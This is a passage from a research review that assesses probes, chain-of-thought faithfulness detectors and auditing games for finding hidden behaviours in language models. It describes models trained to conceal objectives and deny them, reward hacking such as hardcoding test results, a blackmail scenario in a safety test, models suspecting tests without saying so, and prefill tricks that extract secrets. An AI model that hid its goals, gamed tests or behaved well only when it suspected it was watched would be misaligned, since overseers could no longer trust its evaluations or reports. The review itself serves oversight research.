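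This is stronger evidence than the AUROC alone, but the researchers also applied the push while the model was writing its final answer, so some of the effect may come from favouring the word "yes" at the end, without any earlier commitment. They also tried one reasoning model, which is trained to think at length before it answers. They could partly predict its answers with a probe but had little success changing them.

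Even a direction that changes the answer explains little about why the model chose that answer. When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to their directions, the top words were general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. An observer would learn that the model was leaning towards "impossible", but not which detail of the statement was responsible.

### How far the written reasoning lags behind the answer

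Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the model's answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Most of the team work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products.

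At each point in the reasoning, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice among four options. The first was a probe. The second cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done in 2023. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and named the answer that text was heading towards, or replied "N/A" if it didn't indicate one.

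For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a linear probe, which uses the activation at one token, was right 31.9% of the time averaged over all positions, barely better than the 28.2% for a control trained on random labels. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, was right 88.0% of the time. A linear probe's failure on a long chain of thought may therefore mean only that it used the activation at the wrong token.

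On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader reached similar accuracy later. In one example, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about the term "New World Order" was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

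For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, all three methods started low and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the mismatch was still substantial on hard questions.

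The gap between the probe and Gemini, which read the reasoning text, overstates what an outside observer would miss. The researchers told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so its score measures what the text had disclosed. An observer free to solve the questions could probably have predicted many of the answers to recall questions without seeing any of the model's reasoning.

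The probe did not clearly beat the forced answer either. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often. Anyone who can interrupt the model can therefore get much the same information without its activations, which is another instance of the elicitation confounder. The probe had a clearer advantage on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, possibly because interrupting those models worked poorly.

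A probe takes less compute to run at every step, so it is useful for stopping a model that has already reached its answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

Some of the reasoning was genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those responses contained less than half as many signs of hesitation or backtracking per step as the others (0.020 compared with 0.045). Such signs are therefore some evidence that the model's answer was in doubt. However, hesitations did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

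Neither the probe nor the forced answer can show whether the model used its written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested this with activation patching. They took activations from a run without reasoning, copied them over those at the reasoning tokens, and checked whether this reduced the probability of the answer more than copying at random positions did. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the two had almost the same effect. However, the test would miss cases where a model uses the reasoning tokens in early layers and carries the result to other positions. The published charts of individual models also cover only 20 prompts each.

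### Nine tasks where reading the reasoning falls short

In the experiments so far, the label was the model's answer, which is easy to record. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) looked for harder prediction tasks, on which a capable language model reading the chain of thought does badly. They chose nine and established most of the labels by running the studied model many times, since a single run may be unrepresentative.

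In one task, a user gives Google's Gemma 3 27B a puzzle, mentions a command it can use to delete itself if it gets frustrated, and then rejects every answer. After about a dozen rejected answers to a question about the holes in a sliced bagel, Gemma wrote about "something akin to… panic", and it later issued the command. The methods had to predict whether the command would appear in the next reply. A case counted as positive if the command appeared in at least 80% of 30 repeated runs. The other eight tasks used Qwen3-32B.

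They compared five kinds of method. Three were probes on the model's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe, and an SAE probe, which used the strengths of SAE features. The fourth was a TF-IDF classifier, which used only word frequencies in the chain of thought and gave more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The fifth was a language-model reader, GPT-5.2, which was given a description of the task, either alone or with a few labelled examples.

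Each method was tested on familiar data, which resembled its training data, and on shifted data. For most tasks, the shifted data covered a new subject. For example, a detector trained on moral dilemmas was tested on sarcasm. For predicting self-deletion and the end of reasoning, the test data stayed the same and the training data came from other subjects. The shifted results matter more because a classifier can do well on familiar data by learning a quirk of the dataset.

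For the seven yes-or-no tasks, the main score was the share of positive cases a method labels positive multiplied by the share of negative cases it labels negative. This is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used. Flipping a coin scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and always answering yes scores zero.

| What the method had to predict | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90; the readers did worse than guessing |
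| Whether Gemma will delete itself in its next reply | Linear and SAE probes scored highest |
| Whether this reasoning will make the model report more or less confidence than usual | All methods were close to guessing |
| Whether the user's opinion swayed the answer | Word frequencies held up best; probes and readers fell to about chance |
| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | The attention probe did best, at 0.67 |
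| Whether the answer is one the model rarely gives | Most methods were close to guessing |
| Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than usual | Readers did well, and the attention probe matched them |
| How undecided the model is partway through | Every method did worse than always guessing the average |
| Which earlier sentences could be deleted without changing the outcome | No method did particularly well |

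On six of the nine tasks, the best non-reader method, trained or not, beat the best reader. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the trained methods. To predict when the reasoning would end, the probes learned from 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 saw a handful at most. The readers were also biased towards answering yes on this task. Half the cases were positive, but on shifted data the readers answered yes in 93% to 100% of cases. A better prompt might fix some of this bias, although several attempts by the researchers did not.

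#### Thresholds and shortcuts

Some of the failures on shifted data are calibration errors. Each method needs a threshold to turn its score into a yes or a no, and the researchers set that threshold on data like the training data. On several tasks, a method still ranked the new cases fairly well, but its threshold was too high or too low for them. For self-deletion, the confidence-rating readers had about the same AUROC as the probes, so most of the probes' lead came from better thresholds. An auditor could correct this kind of error with even a few labelled cases from the new setting.

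Shortcuts in the data are a more serious problem. In an early version of the professor task, the hint sometimes pointed to a wrong answer, and readers reached an AUROC above 0.96. They could do this just by checking for wrong answers that matched the hint, since these had probably come from it. The researchers then made every hint correct, so that an answer could equally have come from the professor or the model's own work. On familiar data, the readers still scored highest, at 0.77, against 0.66 for the linear probe and 0.65 for word frequencies. On shifted data, the reader without examples fell to 0.46 and word frequencies to 0.40. The attention probe scored highest there, at 0.67, but that result rests on only 20 questions and needs repeating.

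The task about the user's opinion still has a shortcut. A remark is most likely to sway a model that is already undecided, so the swayed responses come mostly from questions the model is unsure about. A baseline that measured only how undecided the model was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83 on the shifted data. Indecision is legitimate evidence about whether the answer would change without the remark. But a detector that relies on it has not detected the remark's influence, and it would also flag a model that is simply unsure.

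A stable score can also be misleading. In the task about rare answers, the word-frequency classifier kept 98% of its score when the data shifted, falling from 0.246 to 0.241, but both scores are at the level of a coin flip.

A later version of this work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The reviewers often did no better than chance, and different methods won on different tasks. The researchers then combined all the methods, using familiar data to choose among them, and beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. Internal and text-based methods therefore seem to detect partly different things, but nobody yet knows which single method to use on a new task.

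### Detecting unfaithful reasoning when the labels are known

Detectors of unfaithful reasoning also need labelled examples, and the labels can come from human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) scored eleven detection methods against annotations by people who had read the reasoning. The annotators mainly looked for arguments made after the fact and for spurious chains of reasoning, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026).

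Another way to label faithfulness is to design tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate steps it must have computed, so no one has to judge whether its reasoning is faithful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this in a 2026 benchmark called BonaFide. These labels are more objective, but they are tied to those particular tasks, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. On BonaFide, some detectors that alter the reasoning and check how the answer responds had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate faithful reasoning as less faithful than unfaithful reasoning.

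Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, report that result and a similar reversal in the human annotations of *FaithCoT-Bench*. They also found that detectors were mostly detecting whether the answer was wrong. The annotators had labelled 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. Using an answer key to flag every wrong answer, without reading any reasoning, would give an AUROC of about 0.70.

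The researchers therefore scored the detectors separately on right and wrong answers. The AUROCs in the table come from slightly different subsets of the data.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Number of steps that the earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.518 |
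| GPT-4o-mini reading the reasoning | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, no automatic measure did detectably better than guessing, although the samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage. The language-model reader still had some success on these answers. It was a small 2024 model given a single prompt, so a current model might do better.

The step-removal measure worked only when the researchers turned it upside down. For a chain of thought $C$ with $T$ steps and a final answer $a$, it is

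$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left| P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \text{ without step } i) \right|$$

A high value means that the answer depends on the stated steps. Faithful chains with right answers had the lowest average, 0.230, compared with 0.405 for right answers that the annotators thought the model had justified after the fact. This is the reverse of what we would expect if dependence on the stated steps were a sign of faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in a missing step itself, while a model that can't solve it depends on every line of the argument it has made up. If so, it is only weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning when an answer survives deletions, as most did when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots.

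The link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness may partly arise because annotators judge reasoning more harshly when they can see that the answer is wrong. The reversal of the step-removal measure doesn't depend on this, since it also appeared in a separate set of examples that didn't use annotators.

#### Probes trained on these labels

Angdembay and colleagues then trained linear probes on the two open models in the benchmark. On wrong answers, where the automatic measures had failed, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of about 0.67, while the result for Qwen-2.5-7B was not significant. On right answers, the Qwen probe reached a significant 0.70, while the Llama result was inconclusive, with only 26 unfaithful examples. In both models, probes trained on right answers failed on wrong ones, and vice versa, so an auditor couldn't train one probe and use it for both.

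For Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores had almost no correlation with those of the language-model reader (0.05), and combining the two worked slightly better than the reader alone. This suggests that the activations contained some information that the reader's scores did not capture. The result comes from 144 responses by one model, and a stronger reader might have matched the combination on its own.

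Human annotations are scarce, so the researchers tried two ways of producing unfaithful reasoning in bulk. First, they gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write a justification. Probes detected these justifications in all seven models, but the same probes did no better than chance on reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful. Second, they took problems that a model had got wrong, added a remark from the user suggesting the right answer, and kept the responses that switched to it without mentioning the remark. These examples were harder to detect, but Llama probes trained on them had some success on the human-labelled wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616 over all layers. A probe's high score on artificial data may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on real cases.

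The researchers also tested how well a classifier performed without the activations from the reasoning. The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing responses that switched after the remark from ordinary correct ones.

| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the reasoning | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Text of the reasoning | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Simple surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
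| Activations after the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |

The probe is ahead, but by only about 0.08 for Qwen. The question alone helps a classifier because the switched responses all come from problems the model had failed and the ordinary ones from problems it had solved, so the classifier can partly rely on difficulty. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers asked the failed problems again without the remark, the models solved 59% of them, so many of the switches may have been unrelated to the remark.

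Two other studies report better results for internal methods. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model was arguing for a hinted answer without admitting it. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the full chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and the study used only multiple-choice questions with planted hints, so the comparison could change with a larger model reading the chain of thought or with subtler influences than planted hints.

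*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tested a detector called VERITAS on BonaFide and the four parts of *FaithCoT-Bench*. Its average score was 0.749 for a Qwen model and 0.737 for a Llama model, where guessing scores 0.5. The best other method scored 0.655 for Qwen and 0.644 for Llama, where it was a probe on the last token of the reasoning. However, if wrong answers are again much more likely to be unfaithful, a detector can earn part of its score by recognising wrong answers.

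### Concealed shortcuts

Reward hacking is a promising target for probes because the cheating leaves evidence that researchers can use as labels, even when the model doesn't admit to it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes built from a direction in activation space, found by comparing average activations on simple synthetic coding examples. It reports that the probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models missed when reading the chain of thought.

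To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked at which ordinary web texts activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts make it unlikely that the direction merely tracks some feature of code. But they only discuss cheating, so the probe might also respond when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, or warns a user about one. Testing the probe on honest runs that mention cheating would be a good way to check.

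Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. Reward hacking here covers a wide range of behaviour, including copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. Where 96% of runs contain a hack, a detector that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time, so a probe's value there depends on how well it recognises the few runs without one. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so tests by an outside group would make it more convincing.

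A probe like this could be especially useful in a case like Google's training run, where the model's reasoning mentioned a shrinking share of its hacks. A high score means that the run resembles known cheating. But an auditor might also want to know which flaw in the task the model exploited and whether fixing it would make the model solve the problem honestly, and the score doesn't show either.

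Labels are hardest to get when nobody knows what the model is hiding. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tried to do without them. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and wrote plausible reasoning in both cases. The researchers then applied transcoders made for the original Gemma to the retrained model. Wherever the transcoders could no longer reproduce the activations, the training had presumably added something new.

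Most of the mismatch was in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt tested. The pattern was nearly the same for right and wrong hints (correlation 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints regardless of their content. But a harmless change in how the model formats its answers would also look the same for right and wrong hints, and their own control points to this simpler explanation. The hint-specific part of the change was about ten times smaller than the total, and the method couldn't separate it from formatting changes.

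So the method detected that the model had changed, which anyone who had just retrained it would already know. Removing the hints from the same questions reveals the model's dependence on them much more clearly, because accuracy drops by 60 points, but only someone who already suspects the hints would think to do this.

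## Auditing exercises and reports from deployed models

Much of the evidence in favour of internal tools comes from auditing games. Researchers train a model to hide a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, then give the model to investigators who don't know what it is hiding. The researchers compare how often investigators find the secret with and without a tool. The score depends only on naming the behaviour, so investigators never have to predict a decision, although someone who discovers that a model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions could probably predict some of its answers.

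### The hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced these games. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferences for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did.

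Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective. This is weak evidence for interpretability because, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended heavily on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the target model but failed with one that had not been trained on the fictional paper. The first SAE may mainly have been a complicated way to search the training data.

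Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. Their investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. To win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, whether they had other interpretability tools or only conversation. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

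Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias at a layer just before the target's midpoint, which helped the researchers choose that layer for training the NLA. Explanations from NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often named individual habits but never mentioned reward models. An auditor facing an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so it contained some information about the fictional paper from the beginning, although an auditor with access to a model's weights could start from a copy too.

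The NLA's advantage also depended on what else the agent could use. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fictional paper, it often found the paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

For predicting decisions, it matters more that the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mostly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause. An observer needs to know about the chocolate to predict the target's next recipe, and the agents learned about it by talking to the model.

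### Secret words, hidden instructions and the user's gender

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* used three kinds of target model. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The third tailors its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to name it from a single response and the output of one method.

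Simple prompting tricks revealed the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. One prefilled the target's reply with "My secret is:". Another had the target write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. The logit lens and SAEs also helped the auditor with these two secrets, but less. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret. Every method mostly failed on direct questions about the secret word. The prompting tricks worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

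The same readouts from the original models, taken before they had learned any secrets, served as a control. These didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The internal tools were therefore detecting something that the training had added.

In the paper that introduced activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues tested them on the same three kinds of target. They asked the oracle one direct question about the target's activations instead of using the earlier study's multi-step procedures. The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier internal tool. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets. The exception was presumably the encoded instruction, which prefilling had revealed more than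 90% of the time.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on the wording of the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. In a real audit, nobody would have the answers needed to make that choice.

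### AuditBench: 56 targets and 14 behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test whether such results hold across many targets. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 documents about a fictional model that behaved that way. All four were then trained not to confess. In each pair, one model learned to imitate conversations with the confessions edited out, while the other had stronger training that also penalised the original confessions.

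The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
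| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from PETRI, the automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the technique and gives the agent all the results at once. Without the helper, the agent used the same techniques poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

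The internal tools were less successful than the best black-box ones. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same targets. The internal tools made almost no difference on targets that had learned from conversations with the weaker training. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

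These last differences are small for the amount of data. Each group has 14 targets with 16 runs each, so variation between runs gives the chat-only rate a standard error of up to about 3 points. But there is no sign that any tool helped in the hardest group, with stronger training and example conversations, where the best tool was only 2.1 points ahead of chat alone.

An individual case can make a tool look much better than it is. On one easy target, the agent found scepticism towards specific laws on AI in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it also succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with prefilling and a helper, which needs no internal access. No internal tool helped with the target that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when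 the helper had the target write messages from imaginary users, many of whom said they worked at Anthropic.

Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering led targets to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use this evidence better, though it might also find more behaviours by chatting.

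### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

These results are mixed, but internal tools did better in the games than in CHIVE, where they gave no improvement over the transcript alone. One reason is that training a model on a narrow subject can leave signs of that subject in its activations, even when it processes unrelated text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the activation:

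$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i) \right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts, "ft" is the fine-tuned model and "base" is the original. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and both models read the same ones, so what remains after averaging must come mostly from the training. The researchers then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into tokens with the logit lens and a similar method. They also added it to the model's activations while it generated text, to exaggerate the effect.

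Training on sequences of numbers had given one of their models a preference for cats. Its average difference translated into tokens that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to work out what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only prompt the model, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better on specific details. Again, the task was to describe the training rather than predict decisions.

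Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, but sometimes also weakened what the model was supposed to learn. The same problem affected a first draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The models with a secret word had trained only on data about the secret, and the internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, the researchers added at least ten unrelated examples for each relevant one.

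Karvonen and colleagues made a similar change, using ordinary chat for half of the training data, when they tested activation oracles on models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations before and after training, and an agent used its answers to describe the model. These descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the bad advice. Minder and colleagues' method scored about the same, and both were only slightly ahead of black-box approaches. The models and scoring differ from those behind the 30-fold result, but a smaller advantage is what one would expect if the traces had produced much of the 30-fold advantage.

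In the CHIVE paper, Karvonen and colleagues use these traces to explain their negative result. When a secret has been fine-tuned into a model, an investigator can look for concepts in the activations that don't appear in the prompt. For example, finding the concept of gold is a good clue if nobody has mentioned gold. But when Gemma misreads `randomNum` because of the names `max` and `min`, those names are already in the prompt, so the investigator learns nothing new by finding them in the activations.

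This explanation also fits the hardest AuditBench targets. Those models have a hidden behaviour from fine-tuning, yet no tool helped much, so fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee a trace that tools can read. Karvonen and colleagues cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al., 2026) for the more general point that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on the training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace found a similar dependence when they retrained the used-car models. A tool may therefore succeed on one set of targets because of how researchers made them.

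### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also uses these tools on models it is about to release. Nobody has deliberately planted a behaviour in these models, so researchers have no known answer to check their findings against and must confirm each one in some other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Claude Opus 4.6, some better confirmed than others.

The most convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, NLA descriptions mentioned the language the model would answer in well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still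 answered in Russian.

They suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found such data. This case resembles an auditing game because a fault in training had put something into the activations that wasn't obvious from the prompt, and the NLA could detect it.

In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive. A form of circuit tracing supported the first part of this account by showing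 a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeting one for numbers ending in 92. It doesn't confirm the interpretation about deception, which matters more for judging the model's honesty.

The researchers also tested an explanation by changing the model's activations. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward for even numbers appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at a single token. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change of the same kind.

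This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But an observer could have found the cause without the NLA by deleting the formula, which was visible in the prompt. Without that prompt, the model always gave an odd number. Changing the size of the reward could also greatly change how often the model gave even numbers.

#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Opus 4.6 may often suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run it declined to do so, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but according to an NLA description, the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results don't reliably predict how it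 will behave in use.

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade the NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description did. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% on real conversations from its chat service. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test.

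The rates depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$. The low rate on real conversations shows that false alarms are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The rule can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a response of several thousand. The researchers advise using the rates only to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

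The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief. First, they compared tests with real use. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test, and the NLA rates rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The rates fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

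The steering result is less informative than it looks because the researchers added the awareness direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may only have been reporting what they had added. The rewritten prompts could lower reported awareness even if the NLA detected only the style of an exam question. The researchers instructed the grader to ignore descriptions of format alone, and its judgements matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 examples. This makes that explanation less likely, but it is still hard to tell from a short description whether the model recognised a benchmark or suspected a trap.

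It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might also work, but they prefer the NLA because a model asked later may draw new conclusions, and a deceptive one might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but showing that the NLA is more accurate would require comparing the two methods on the same transcripts.

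Even an accurate measure of suspicion wouldn't show whether the model would have blackmailed the engineer if it had believed the situation was real. The tools failed to improve this kind of prediction in CHIVE.

### Do auditors need a tool to suggest the cause?

Defenders of these tools often argue that the tools don't have to be reliable, because an auditor can use them to generate hypotheses and then test those hypotheses with slower, more trustworthy methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this because researchers starting an audit have only vague ideas about why a model acted strangely, and an NLA doesn't require a precise question. They find it hard to imagine what they could have asked a question-answering tool to find the Russian case. They also give more weight to unprompted descriptions, because a tool that is asked about Russian could guess from the question that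 Russian is the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on the four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause. Two were the language and calculator cases. In the third, the model chose a poem's rhyme a line in advance. In the fourth, the model kept giving a wrong answer after its reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models, which had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, and asked each model ten times for five likely explanations. The table shows how often the published cause came first and how often it was among the first three.

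| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the rigged calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

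So a model without access to activations could usually suggest the right cause within three guesses. Karvonen and colleagues expect this to be typical, and think a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find a roughly correct explanation for an unexpected behaviour. If they are right, the hard part of an audit is telling good hypotheses from bad ones.

The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the test's descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at them. The rhyme case is also less surprising than the others, because an earlier study had already reported such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and may have been in the models' training data. Four cases are too few to support a general rule. But the published cases are probably among the better examples of what the tool can do, so it is significant that a few guesses would have matched them.

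The NLA could still be useful in the Russian case despite this result, because references to Russian before the word "vodka" gave the researchers a reason to look at the training data first. A list of three guesses gives no such evidence for any of them. A fair comparison would give one group of auditors the NLA and another a list of guesses from a language model, and measure which group finds the faulty data sooner.

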